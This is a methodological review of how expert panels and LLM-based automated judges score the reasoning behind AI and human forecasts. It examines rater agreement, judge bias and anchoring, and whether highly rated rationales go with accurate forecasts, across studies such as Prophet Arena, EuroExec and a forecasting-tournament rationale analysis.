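In *Meta-Learning Reinforcement Learning for Crypto-Return Prediction*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) used only five experts but measured the agreement among them. Two were professional cryptocurrency analysts with more than three years' experience, two were doctoral students in quantitative finance and machine learning, and one was a researcher at a hedge fund. They rated answers to 50 randomly selected prompts from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each answer. One of the models was Meta-RL-Crypto, a small Llama model that Wang, Guan and colleagues had fine-tuned to predict cryptocurrency returns from market data and news.

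| Model | Soundness | Completeness | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-RL-Crypto | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

The experts had a fourth criterion, consistency, which was whether the reasoning agreed with its own assumptions and the earlier context. The published results omit it without explanation and give no confidence intervals. If these experts' ratings vary about as much as those in the earlier example, which also had five raters and 50 questions, Meta-RL-Crypto's lead of 0.4 over GPT-4 is only just large enough to be convincing.

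Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71 and Kendall's W was 0.78. If alpha is a fair estimate of one expert's reliability, the average of all five experts' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.92. The experts agreed far more than the raters in Mohsin's study of answers about annual reports, possibly because the answers differed more in quality. Wang and colleagues print one answer in which a model predicts that a token will rise because it is Monday and prices usually go up. The answer got three 2s and a 1, and experts would easily agree that it is poor.

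The other printed example got a 5 for soundness, which is harder to defend. Its argument is that investors will move into other coins because bitcoin's share of the market has risen and trading in ether has fallen. But a rising share means bitcoin has grown relative to the other coins, and the excerpt gives no reason why this should reverse. Traders often expect money to flow into smaller coins after bitcoin has done well, so the experts may have supplied the missing step themselves. If they all did so, their ratings would agree closely even though the reasoning was incomplete.

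The comparison models were also weak. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and ChatGPT-3.5 in 2022, while the test prices date from 2025. In a separate trading test, Wang and colleagues compared Meta-RL-Crypto with four other systems, including GPT-4, DeepSeek and Gemini. GPT-4 had the lowest return in rising, flat and falling markets, but it was the strongest rival the experts rated. The experts' scores therefore don't show whether Meta-RL-Crypto explains its forecasts better than DeepSeek or Gemini would. The paper also labels a period in which bitcoin rose 36% as bearish and one in which it fell 19% as bullish, so its other figures may also contain errors.

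In both of these panels, the organisers had built the winning system. Ahamed and colleagues instead used experts to check whether *TFRBench* had kept the right reference traces. Their programs generated 103,660 candidate traces and discarded 84% of them. They kept a trace only if an automated verifier gave it at least 4 out of 5 for consistency between its text and its numbers, and if its forecast had a smaller error than repeating the last seasonal cycle.

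Three experts, ranging from doctoral students close to graduation to a staff research scientist, rated 20 samples. They saw neither the verifier's scores nor the forecast errors.

| Criterion | Reference samples | Discarded samples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain relevance | 4.26 | 3.67 | 0.59 |
| Forecasting correctness | 3.88 | 2.72 | 1.16 |
| Event relevance | 4.17 | 3.50 | 0.67 |
| Logic-to-number consistency | 4.07 | 3.78 | 0.29 |

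The experts preferred the reference samples on every criterion, but 20 samples are too few to establish anything but a large gap. If half of them were reference samples and scores within each group had a standard deviation of 0.8, a gap would have to be about 0.75 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Only the gap in forecasting correctness is that large. The gap was smallest on consistency, which is odd because the verifier was supposed to select for consistency.

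The result for forecasting correctness is hard to interpret because Ahamed and colleagues don't say whether the experts saw the actual values. If the experts saw them, they could tell which forecasts had failed, even without the error figures, and knowing the outcome may have influenced their other scores too. Otherwise, it is unclear how they judged correctness.

The experts' scores correlated at 0.70 with the verifier's. With 20 samples, the 95% interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.87, so the true correlation could be modest or very strong. The samples came from both the kept and the discarded traces, which may also have raised the correlation by including more very good and very bad traces than a random sample would. The verifier only filtered the reference traces. A different model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored the models on the benchmark, so the correlation is not direct evidence that those scores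 are right.

### Checking an explanation against a reference

In *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025) asked the narrower question of whether an explanation contained the right points. They used a benchmark of 71 tasks in which a model gets a series of past values and a text it needs to forecast well. In one task, some past values are zero because of maintenance. The right explanation is that the forecast should ignore those zeros and continue the underlying trend and seasonal pattern.

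The researchers wrote a reference explanation like this for every task. They then recruited five people per task through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, and asked whether the reference was correct and sufficient. At least four of the five agreed on every task.

Next, models explained how the text should affect each forecast, and raters decided whether the explanation contained the reference's key points. Three language models judged all the explanations. Five people also judged each item in a subset of 60, and the majority decided. They accepted 22% of the explanations from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 50% from a Qwen model with 7 billion, and 75% to 89% from larger models.

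These percentages seem to be based on only eight or nine explanations per model. If 89% means eight out of nine, the 95% interval runs from about 52% to almost 100%. The human verdicts are therefore enough to distinguish the weakest model from the best, but not to rank the larger models.

The five raters' majority vote matched the automated judges on 91.7% to 93.3% of the items, with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.84. This isn't directly comparable with agreement between two individual experts, because a majority vote is steadier than one person's opinion. The narrow question probably helped, but it can't fully explain the high agreement, because the meteorologists who checked single claims in *Zephyrus-R1* also had a narrow question and agreed much less. A clearer difference is that Ashok and colleagues gave their raters a short statement of the right answer, while the meteorologists had to decide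 whether one weather report supported another.

The reference is also the reason non-experts could do the rating. Writing it takes expertise, but raters only have to recognise the same point in different words. This requires a right answer that people can agree on in advance, and the benchmark's tasks have one because the text makes clear what should happen to the forecast.

For the rate decision in Marland, a panel could safely list "the governor's remark makes a cut less likely". Traces A and B would both pass, since Trace A includes the point that the remark could delay a cut and the forecast falls in Trace B. But nobody could verify in advance how many percentage points the remark should take off the forecast. Trace A would pass despite its invented base rate, unless the list included the correct figure, 6 out of 24.

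A forecasting panel could therefore use yes-or-no items for facts already settled when the forecast was made, which would also save the experts' time. It could keep the 1-to-5 scale for depth, where a fixed list would miss good arguments.

Ashok and colleagues scored models' explanations and forecasts separately, and found that a model that explains an effect correctly doesn't always use that explanation in its forecast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the best models in the study, combined a correct explanation with a much improved forecast on 75% of the tasks. On some of the others, they explained the effect correctly but their forecasts didn't improve enough.

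For *TimeOmni-o1*, two doctoral students marked 1,000 reasoning traces, 280 of them for forecasting tasks, as pass or fail. A trace failed if it contradicted the data, the accompanying text or the answer, or if it contained a factual error. On average, 97.7% of the forecasting traces passed.

The two reviewers gave the same verdict on 96.6% of the traces. But about 94% or 95% of the traces passed, so two people who passed traces at random at that rate would agree about 90% of the time. Correcting for this would give a kappa of roughly 0.67, which is still good. The high pass rate is not evidence that a model can forecast, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had already seen the values it was supposed to predict when it wrote these traces as training material.

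### The designs side by side

In *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* (2026), three people rated three reports on the NASDAQ-100 share index. The reports explained market data and were not forecasts. Each rater had to have used stock market reports for work within the previous month, which is a more precise requirement than years of experience.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses 105,780 ratings of 9,831 rationales from a forecasting tournament, far more ratings than any panel above collected. Forecasters rated how useful the rationales were after making their own forecasts on the same questions. But people wrote the rationales, so the ratings don't show how readers respond to a model's reasoning.

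The table also includes Yang and colleagues, who had people score 170 predictions in order to test Prophet Arena's automated judge.

| Study | Raters | Material | Method | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koa and colleagues | 25 finance professionals | 15 samples, three models | 1 to 5 on the five criteria | Model names hidden |
| Wang and colleagues | Five finance and cryptocurrency specialists | 50 prompts, three models | 1 to 5 on four criteria, three of them published | Model names hidden, agreement measured |
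| Ahamed and colleagues | Three experts, from doctoral students to a staff scientist | 20 samples, kept and discarded | Scores on four criteria | Verifier's scores and forecast errors hidden |
| Ashok and colleagues | Five non-experts per item | 60 explanations | Yes or no, against a reference | Verified references, majority vote |
| *TimeOmni-o1* | Two doctoral students | 1,000 training traces, 280 for forecasting | Pass or fail | Independent reviews, agreement measured |
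| Yang and colleagues | Human raters | 170 predictions | Prophet Arena's five dimensions | Blinded, same rubric as the judge |

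## Panels used to check automated judges

Koa and colleagues needed 25 finance professionals to score 15 samples. A benchmark that collects new forecasts every day has thousands of traces to score. Many recent papers therefore use an automated judge, a language model that scores traces in place of people. A human panel scores only a sample of the traces, and the researchers compare the two sets of scores to decide whether to trust the judge with the rest. *TFRBench* had experts rate 20 samples for this purpose.

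### What counts as passing

These studies all follow much the same procedure. The researchers put their rubric into a prompt, often with an example, and run the judge on every trace. They then draw a random sample of traces, remove the models' names and the judge's scores, and have people score the sample with the same rubric. Agreement between the judge's scores and people's scores shows that the judge applies the rubric as people do, but not whether the rubric is good.

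There is no accepted threshold for how closely an automated judge must match an expert panel, and there probably shouldn't be one, because the agreement needed depends on how the judge is used. A judge that always scores a point too low is good enough for ranking models but not for reporting their actual scores.

How well an automated judge appears to perform also depends on how the researchers measure agreement. Suppose people score 100 traces and give 80 of them a 4, ten a 3 and ten a 5. One judge gives every trace a 4 without reading it. Another always scores one point below the people. The first judge matches 80 of the people's scores and the second matches none, even though only the second ranks the traces as the people do.

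| | Judge that always gives 4 | Judge that is one point too strict |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, ignoring direction | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Within one point | 100% | 100% |
| Same score | 80% | 0% |
| Correlation | Undefined | 1.00 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | −0.19 |

The useless judge scores five times better on average gap than the strict judge, even though the strict judge ranks every trace correctly. Kappa correctly gives the useless judge a poor score, but it gives the strict judge one too. A check should therefore report at least the average gap and its direction, a correlation, and chance-corrected agreement.

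### Prophet Arena

Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge for Prophet Arena. Its prompt included one evaluation that a human expert had assessed, about an event outside the test set. To check the judge, they randomly sampled 170 events with reasoning traces and had people score each trace on the five dimensions, without seeing which model had written it or the judge's scores. Yang and colleagues call these scorers "human raters" and do not mention any expertise. The results therefore show how closely the judge matches people who have read the rubric, and specialists might have scored the traces differently.

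| Dimension | Average gap between people and judge | Range of the judge's averages for 11 models and settings |
|---|---|---|
| Sources used | 0.43 | 2.97 to 3.71 |
| Evidence extracted | 0.42 | 2.88 to 3.74 |
| Combination and weighting | 0.43 | 2.29 to 4.14 |
| Uncertainties and counterpoints | 0.44 | 2.87 to 3.95 |
| Mapping to final probabilities | 0.37 | 2.14 to 3.97 |

On every dimension, more than 94% of the human scores were within one point of the judge's. Yang and colleagues call the gaps "strikingly low", but the example above shows why small gaps alone don't validate the judge.

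The published figures do allow a rough estimate of the correlation. Together, the average gaps and their variances imply a mean squared difference of about 0.48 between people and judge. If the two sets of scores have the same average and the same variance V, then:

correlation = 1 − 0.48 / (2V)

The correlation is 0.76 if the standard deviation is 1 point, 0.51 if it is 0.7, and only 0.04 if it is 0.5. For mapping, the judge's averages for the different models have a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a correlation below 0.4 is unlikely if the sample covered the models evenly. For sources, the standard deviation of those averages is below 0.3, so the same small gap is much weaker evidence.

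The check is also too small to detect a bias towards one model. An even split would give each model about 15 of the 170 traces. At that number, the standard error of the average difference between people and judge is about 0.18, so the check could miss a bias of 0.3 points. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, also scored its own traces. Its scores placed it eighth out of 11 with an average of 3.41, and the next model down averaged 2.83. Bias therefore probably didn't change its own rank, but could have changed the order of models separated by a tenth of a point.

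The judge gave its highest average score to GPT-5 at the high setting (3.88) and its lowest to Llama 4 Scout (2.68). GPT-5 scored 0.95 higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on combining evidence and 0.30 higher on mapping, but the two tied on extracting evidence. Yang and colleagues infer that once models are good at retrieving and extracting evidence, further progress depends mainly on higher-order reasoning.

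The models' scores for combining evidence differ by enough that a fair amount of error by the judge wouldn't erase the gaps. But every model received the same sources from a single search system, so the models had less room to differ on sources and evidence. The scores therefore don't show that better searching would make little difference.

### Agreement on pairs of reports

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) compared the automated judge with experts on pairs of reports. Research agents, which search the web and write at length, produced four reports on each of eight companies, with forecasts of earnings and share prices. Eight finance experts, at least two per report, graded the reports as poor, fair, good or excellent on comprehensiveness, assumptions, coherence and depth. Three language models graded the same reports with the same guidance.

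| Judge | Pairs on which it matched the experts | Correlation with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 0.16 |

Haque and colleagues chose GPT-5 as their judge. Claude Sonnet 4, which came last, was the judge for Prophet Arena. It may still have judged well there, since the rubric, prompt and texts were different, but the result is a good reason to repeat the check for every new task instead of relying on a judge's reputation.

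The two measures also give different results for Gemini, which is close to GPT-5 on correlation but 26 points behind on pairs. Ties are one likely reason, because with only four grades a judge may often give two reports the same grade when the experts see a difference. Such a tie counts as a miss on the pair but hardly changes the correlation.

On reports from Perplexity's agent, Claude Sonnet 4 matched the experts on none of the pairs, and the table of correlations has a dash instead of a value. Both results would occur if Claude had given all those reports the same grade, as the judge that always answers 4 does.

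The experts checked GPT-5's grading only on reports by AI agents. The main finding from GPT-5's grades is that professional analysts write better reports than the agents do. Reports from one research firm averaged 2.84 out of 4, compared with 2.31 for the best agent's reports. The finding is plausible, but it depends on GPT-5 grading analysts' reports as experts would, and a sample of only agents' reports can't show that it does. Adding a few analysts' reports to the sample would have tested this directly.

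### Failed reports make a judge look good

In *CLIMATEAGENT*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge reports on 85 climate-data tasks, such as tracking tropical cyclones or measuring drought. It compared the text and figures with a reference prepared by experts and scored readability, scientific rigour, completeness and visual quality from 1 to 10. Their system averaged 8.32, and a simpler one based on GPT-5 averaged 3.26. They justify using a model as the judge by citing earlier work in which such judges correlated highly with experts.

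A judge's scores can easily correlate highly with experts' scores when some reports are missing, because the two will agree on those. The simpler system averaged 0.00 on tropical cyclones, although the scale starts at 1, presumably because reports it failed to produce counted as 0. Suppose half of 100 reports are missing and get a 0 from both the judge and the experts. For the other half, both sets of scores average 8 with a standard deviation of 1 but are unrelated to each other. The correlation over all 100 reports is still about 0.97.

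Researchers should leave out failed outputs when they check an automated judge against an expert panel, and should measure agreement separately for each kind of task. No realistic error by the judge could reverse the tropical cyclone result of 7.85 against 0, but the drought scores were 8.57 and 7.87, close enough that a one-point bias towards one system's style would reverse the result.

### Experts who correct the judge's ranking

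Having experts correct the judge's answers saves time. In *WeatherSyn*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for a model that writes four-day weather forecasts from maps of current conditions. Four language models ranked the forecasts that 11 systems wrote for 144 cases, once for factual consistency and once for the quality of the summary. Three experts then reviewed the rankings and could consult the professional's original forecast. A change by one expert was enough to alter which system came first, and the experts settled disagreements by majority vote.

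| Share of first places | Judges alone | After the experts' corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency, best version of WeatherSyn | 33% | 29% |
| Factual consistency, Gemini 3 Pro | 24% | 29% |
| Summary quality, best version of WeatherSyn | 32% | 30% |
| Summary quality, Gemini 3 Pro | 27% | 31% |

After the corrections, WeatherSyn no longer led on either criterion. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless write that their system beats every competitor on all measures. Even before the corrections, the nine-point lead in factual consistency was weak evidence. Its standard error was about six points if the four judges mostly agreed with one another.

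The experts' real disagreement with the judges may have been larger, because people who start from someone else's answer tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. An expert who would have put Gemini first may leave WeatherSyn in first place if the two forecasts are close. A ranking that experts leave unchanged is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than the same ranking produced by the experts themselves.

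Researchers can measure the anchoring by having experts rank a third of the cases from scratch and correct the judges' rankings on the rest, then comparing how often the experts differ from the judges in each group. They could also plant some wrong rankings and count how many the experts fix. If the experts miss half of the planted errors, they have probably missed many of the real ones too.

### Whether a judge can replace the panel

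One argument for automated judges is that people get tired. Zou and Xu (2026), in *BC Protocol*, describe annotators who produce training data under rigid rules and have to redo whatever a reviewer rejects. Drawing on industry interviews and practitioners' accounts, they report that within months these annotators show "cognitive depletion" and lose the ability to notice when a text sounds machine-written. This is a concern for companies with permanent annotation teams, but it applies less to an economist who rates traces for six hours over four sessions.

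In their own experiment on experts' reasoning about fiction, Zou and Xu used GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. Each judge scored 40 texts on five criteria, for a total of 600 ratings. Using models from different companies guards against any one model's bias toward its own style, but the ratings still cover only 40 texts.

Extra judges also help less than extra people if they make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of c, averaging k judges leaves this share of one judge's error variance:

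c + (1 − c)/k

If the judges' errors are independent, three judges reduce the typical error by 42%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, three judges reduce it by only 14%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than 23%.

For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experts wrote 413 questions about business decisions in Europe, based on cases they had worked on, and then graded six models' answers. The questions aren't forecasts, but like forecasts, they have no agreed right answer when the expert reads the response. Two experts graded each answer on a five-part rubric and a checklist written for that question, and ranked all six answers. Each expert spent about five hours on a question, and the whole exercise took more than 4,000 hours.

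Word-matching measures, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with one written by an expert, did badly. They barely separated the models on 32 questions, and one ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first, although the experts ranked it third.

The answer rankings from the automated judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, agreed with each expert's rankings more than the two experts' rankings agreed with each other. For rankings derived from the rubric, Kendall's tau (1 for identical order, 0 for no relation) was 0.48 between judge and expert and 0.35 between experts.

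Agreeing with an expert as well as another expert does is a lower standard for an automated judge than it sounds. Arnal and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29 between two experts' rubric scores for the same answer. If each score is a view that the experts share plus an independent error, a judge that reproduced the shared view perfectly would have a correlation of √0.29 ≈ 0.54 with each expert. Even a noticeably worse judge would therefore exceed the experts' correlation with each other. The average of a large panel is a better standard than a single expert.

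Arnal and colleagues reject the judge for a different reason, which is that it exaggerates. They think its more widely spread scores also explain its high agreement with the experts. This can't be the whole explanation, since Kendall's tau depends only on order and stretching the scores doesn't change it. But the exaggeration itself is clear:

| Model | Experts' rubric average | Judge's rubric average | Judge's average, corrected |
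|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 4.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 3.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 3.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 3.55 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 3.41 |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 3.11 |

The experts' averages differ by up to 1.10 points, and the judge's by up to 1.82. On the checklist, the judge gave all six models lower scores than the experts did, by 1 to 11 percentage points. A company that accepts only answers meeting at least 60% of the checklist would probably reject more answers if it used the judge instead of experts.

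Arnal and colleagues conclude that no automatic measure matches human evaluation. Their data support this for the level of the scores but not for the order of the models, since the automated judge ranked all six models exactly as the experts did on both the rubric and the checklist.

The exaggeration is also regular enough to correct. The last column of the table comes from a straight line fitted to the six pairs of averages:

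corrected score = 1.51 + 0.59 × judge's score

Every corrected average is within 0.1 of the experts'. This makes the method look more accurate than it may be, because the line was fitted to the same six models, and a seventh model with an unusual style might be far off. Still, the result suggests that a panel is better used to correct a judge's scores than to pass or fail the judge. The experts score a sample from every model, and the researchers estimate how the judge's scores differ from the experts' and adjust the remaining scores to match. They have to repeat this for each new forecasting model or judge.

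A corrected average still loses the disagreement between experts, which Arnal and colleagues consider valuable in itself.

### Models that play the expert reader

Some researchers have a model stand in for a particular kind of reader. In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied 660 explanations of forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. Statistical and machine-learning models made the forecasts, and language models explained them. The researchers varied the forecasting model, the language model, the prompt, and whether the prompt included attributions, which are numbers that show how much each input raised or lowered the forecast.

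GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 then scored every explanation from 1 to 5 on accuracy, helpfulness, relevance to a lay reader and relevance to an expert. The scores aren't whole numbers, because the method weights each possible score by the probability that the judge assigns to it:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

The judge's score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, so a judge that gives a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 5 with probability 0.3 produces a 4.3. Lukassen and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.51 with human judgments for this method.

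Attributions significantly affected only the simulated expert's ratings. Explanations averaged 3.97 or 3.94 for expert relevance with the two kinds of attribution, and 3.78 without. The choice of language model mattered far more, and DeepSeek-R1's explanations scored highest. But DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two judges, and averaging its scores with GPT-4's only halves any bias toward its own explanations.

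The rubric partly explains the result about attributions. The judges' instructions define expert relevance as technical soundness for experts in machine learning, and a text with attributions has more technical content. A human machine-learning expert might find the same numbers redundant or misleading. An energy analyst, the kind of expert who would sit on a forecasting panel, might care more about whether the family was on holiday that week.

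The stand-in also can't show how much real experts would disagree, or whether they would check a figure and catch an error made by both the judge and the model that wrote the explanation. It can't show whether the explanation would change what the experts do, such as how much electricity they buy in advance.

An expert panel could test the finding about attributions directly by scoring explanations of the same forecast with and without attributions, in random order. The simulated difference is about 0.3 standard deviations. An 80% chance of detecting an effect that size would require roughly 90 independent pairs, if the differences within pairs vary about as much as the scores. The existing 660 explanations don't provide that many independent pairs because they describe only 12 forecasts, one from each of four models for each of three weeks.

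## Whether highly rated reasoning goes with accurate forecasts

Even if a panel's scores are reliable and an automated judge can reproduce them, the traces the panel rates highest may still come with poor forecasts. Researchers can check this only by comparing scores with outcomes over many forecasts. The largest such comparison so far uses rationales that people wrote.

### Sixty patterns in people's rationales

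In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues studied rationales from a forecasting tournament on world politics and economics that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. This removed stock phrases such as "Affirming prior forecast", which appeared more than 37,000 times, and left 55,463 rationales on 368 questions.

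The researchers then described sixty patterns of reasoning in six families, and predicted for each pattern whether it would go with better or worse forecasts:

| Family | Example | Predicted link with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and emotion | Extreme Confidence: treats the outcome as nearly certain | Negative |
| Analytical reasoning | Statistical Reasoning: uses past cases, a base rate or a statistical model | Positive |
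| Alignment and discipline | Forecast and Rationale Align: the probability fits the outcome and the level of doubt in the text | Positive |
| Evidential sourcing | Source at Face Value: relies on a source without questioning it | Positive |
| Integrative reasoning and framing | FOG Based: consists mostly of vague generalities | Negative |
| Attitude and uncertainty | Wallowing in Uncertainty: complains that the situation is too complex to forecast | Negative |

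The prediction for Source at Face Value looks odd, but the researchers reasoned that using any source is better than unsupported assertion.

GPT-4o scored the rationales. Its prompt contained descriptions of all sixty patterns, followed by the question, the conditions for resolving it, the forecaster's probability and its date, and the rationale. The model scored each pattern 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial or mixed evidence, or 2 for clear evidence. Scoring all the rationales cost about $400.

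These scores depend on showing the model all the patterns together. When GPT-4o scored one pattern at a time on a sample of 500 rationales, it marked the forecast as clearly contradicting the rationale in 497 of them. Only 59.6% of the scores in this test matched the original ones. Smaller changes to the prompt, such as shuffling the patterns, had much less effect.

Ten patterns were too rare to use. The researchers combined the other fifty into one score with LASSO, a form of regression that drops predictors that add little. They estimated the weights on four fifths of the questions and tested them on the remaining fifth, rotating until every question had been in the test set.

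They measured the accuracy of a single forecast against the crowd:

advantage = crowd's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score

The crowd's forecast was the median of the previous 11 people's forecasts. If the crowd's forecast was 40%, a forecaster's was 20% and the event didn't happen, the forecaster's advantage in squared error was 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. To measure a forecaster's accuracy over a season, the researchers standardised the person's score on each question against everyone else's and averaged the results.

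Karvetski and colleagues had registered two hypotheses before the main analysis, namely that the patterns would predict both kinds of accuracy better than older ways of analysing text. The older methods produced 122 measures, including counts of emotional words and a program that detects whether a writer compares the case with similar ones. Both hypotheses held up:

| | Number | Correlation with patterns | Correlation with older measures |
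|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts | 55,463 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Forecasters over a season | 1,770 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The correlation for single forecasts is low partly because single outcomes are so noisy. Averaging over a season removes much of the luck.

If both measures followed normal distributions, which is only roughly true, these numbers would mean that the forecast with the better pattern score is the more accurate of two randomly chosen forecasts about 56% of the time. For two randomly chosen forecasters, the one with the better score would be more accurate about 67% of the time.

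In a separate test across seasons, forecasters' accuracy in one season predicted their accuracy in the next better than patterns in their written reasoning did, with average correlations of 0.70 and 0.55. For single forecasts, the patterns did slightly better than the person's record (0.16 against 0.13). The patterns are most useful when a forecaster has no track record yet.

### Better at finding weak forecasts

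The patterns are much better at identifying bad forecasts than good ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by pattern score. The average advantage over the crowd rose by 0.09 from the lowest group to the third lowest, from −0.13 to −0.04, but by only 0.01 within the middle three groups and 0.02 within the top three. The 0.09 rise is large compared with the gap of about 0.017 between superforecasters and the best models in early 2026. The result for forecasters was similar but less extreme, with rises of 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08 standard deviations.

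This limits how much the scores can improve a combined forecast. When the researchers took the first thirty forecasts on a question and kept only those with the best pattern scores, the median hardly improved, probably because a median is already little affected by most of the outliers that filtering would remove. Choosing people by their average pattern score over a season worked better than filtering individual forecasts. A developer who runs a model eight times and takes the median might therefore gain little by discarding the run with the worst reasoning trace.

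The composite also gave two very similar patterns weights of opposite sign. Extreme Confidence had the largest negative weight, while Inevitable or Impossible had the second-largest positive weight. Because the two patterns overlap, neither weight means much by itself, and a panel shouldn't turn them into advice for forecasters.

The pattern with the largest positive weight, Forecast and Rationale Align, concerns whether the probability matches the rationale, which the usual five criteria leave out. GPT-4o had to see the probability to judge this, so some of the composite's success may come from the probability rather than the reasoning. For example, a forecast of 98% on a question that the crowd considers open is risky whatever the rationale says. Comparing the composite with a score based on the probability alone would show how much the probability contributes.

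GPT-4o might also have memorized the outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015. To check, the researchers applied the same weights to an experiment whose questions resolved in the summer of 2025, after the model's training data ends. The correlations were 0.16 for forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, so memorization can't explain most of the original result.

### The tournament's own ratings

The study's analysis of human ratings is the part most relevant to expert panels. In the tournament's last season, the organisers showed selected rationales, without their probabilities, to forecasters on a parallel platform who had already forecast the same questions. These forecasters rated how useful each rationale was from 1 to 5. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 5,190 of the rationales, which had 58,104 ratings in total.

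The scale referred to a checklist from the tournament's training course, with the mnemonic CHAMPS KNOW:

- **C**omparison classes: find similar past cases.
- **H**unt for the right information.
- **A**djust forecasts as evidence changes.
- **M**athematical and statistical models.
- **P**ost-mortems on forecasting errors.
- **S**elect where to spend time and effort.
- **K**ey players and their incentives.
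- **N**orms and protocols.
- **O**ther perspectives.
- **W**ildcards: allow for unlikely events.

A rating of 1 meant that the rationale was not useful and did not apply the checklist at all, and a 5 meant that it was extremely useful and applied the checklist very well. The checklist has problems as a rubric for a single rationale. Post-mortems and choosing where to spend effort are habits that develop over many forecasts, so one rationale can hardly show them. None of the ten items covers whether the facts are right. A longer rationale also has room for more of the items.

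Longer rationales tended to get higher ratings. The square root of a rationale's word count correlated with its average rating at 0.62, about as strongly as a pattern called Fact Based (0.64), which means that most of the text consists of verifiable statements. But length had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the forecast (−0.03).

The raters tended to prefer concrete, factual rationales to vague or one-sided ones, and the concrete, factual ones did come with slightly better forecasts. But the raters misjudged how much each feature mattered. When the researchers used all the patterns and length together to predict the ratings, length had the largest weight, while extreme confidence, the most important warning sign of an inaccurate forecast, had almost none.

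The next table compares the average rating with the pattern score. It includes the 2025 experiment, in which other participants rated how helpful a rationale was for updating their own forecasts:

| | Number | Correlation of ratings with accuracy | Correlation of patterns with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, single forecasts | 5,190 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Tournament, forecasters | 141 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
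| 2025 experiment, single forecasts | 42,809 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 2025 experiment, forecasters | 2,221 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

In the tournament, the better-rated of two forecasts would have been the more accurate one about 52% of the time, on the same assumption as before. The ratings helped only among the lowest-rated forecasts. The average advantage over the crowd rose from −0.10 in the lowest ninth to −0.05 in the third-lowest, then stayed flat.

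Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain why the tournament's ratings barely predicted accuracy. Pairs of raters agreed poorly, with an average kappa of 0.24 and a correlation of 0.33, but each rationale had about 11 ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 11 such ratings has a reliability of roughly 0.85, so adding more raters would have made almost no difference.

The comparison with the patterns is a little unfair to the raters, though, because GPT-4o saw the probabilities and the raters didn't. The researchers also chose the weights on the patterns to predict accuracy, whereas each rater gave one overall score that couldn't be reweighted. If the raters had scored facts, confidence and use of base rates individually, a regression could have corrected for their preference for length, which is a good practical reason for a panel to score each criterion separately.

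The 2025 experiment also found more support for human ratings, which predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the patterns did, even though the raters again favoured long rationales (0.53). It had only 24 questions, which asked for quantities instead of probabilities. On such questions, a rationale that gives the latest figure may both help the reader and be a sign of a good forecast, but this is a guess. Together, the two results suggest that ratings carry some information about the accuracy of single forecasts, and that the amount varies a lot with the questions and the instructions to raters.

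### From short rationales to long traces

People wrote all of these rationales, and most were short. The 55,463 in the main analysis averaged 60 words, with a median of 35, and the 5,190 that other forecasters rated in the tournament averaged 133 words. A model's reasoning trace can run to a thousand words or more. Applying the results to such traces is therefore an inference, and there are reasons to doubt that they fully apply.

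The main one is that the patterns mostly separate poor rationales from ordinary ones. Only 19% of the human rationales showed any statistical reasoning, and some people wrote little more than a feeling. Metaculus's prompt, by contrast, makes every bot consider the status quo and write a scenario for each outcome. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* shows that a language model can mark such good habits in other models' traces, but the habits can't be used to tell accurate traces from inaccurate ones if nearly all traces show them.

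A second reason is that better-looking reasoning doesn't always come with better forecasts, even in people. The tournament's organisers had randomly assigned some forecasters to a training module on base rates, averaging and common biases. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who took it with 199 who had no training. The trained group's rationales scored higher on five patterns, including Statistical Reasoning and Fact Based, after adjustment for their greater length. But the two groups' accuracy was practically the same (−0.12 against −0.13). With samples of this size, an accuracy benefit of more than about 0.2 standard deviations is unlikely. An earlier analysis of the tournament did find that training helped, and the first of the three seasons here leaned the same way, so the question isn't settled. Still, training models on ratings may improve their rationales much more than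 their forecasts.

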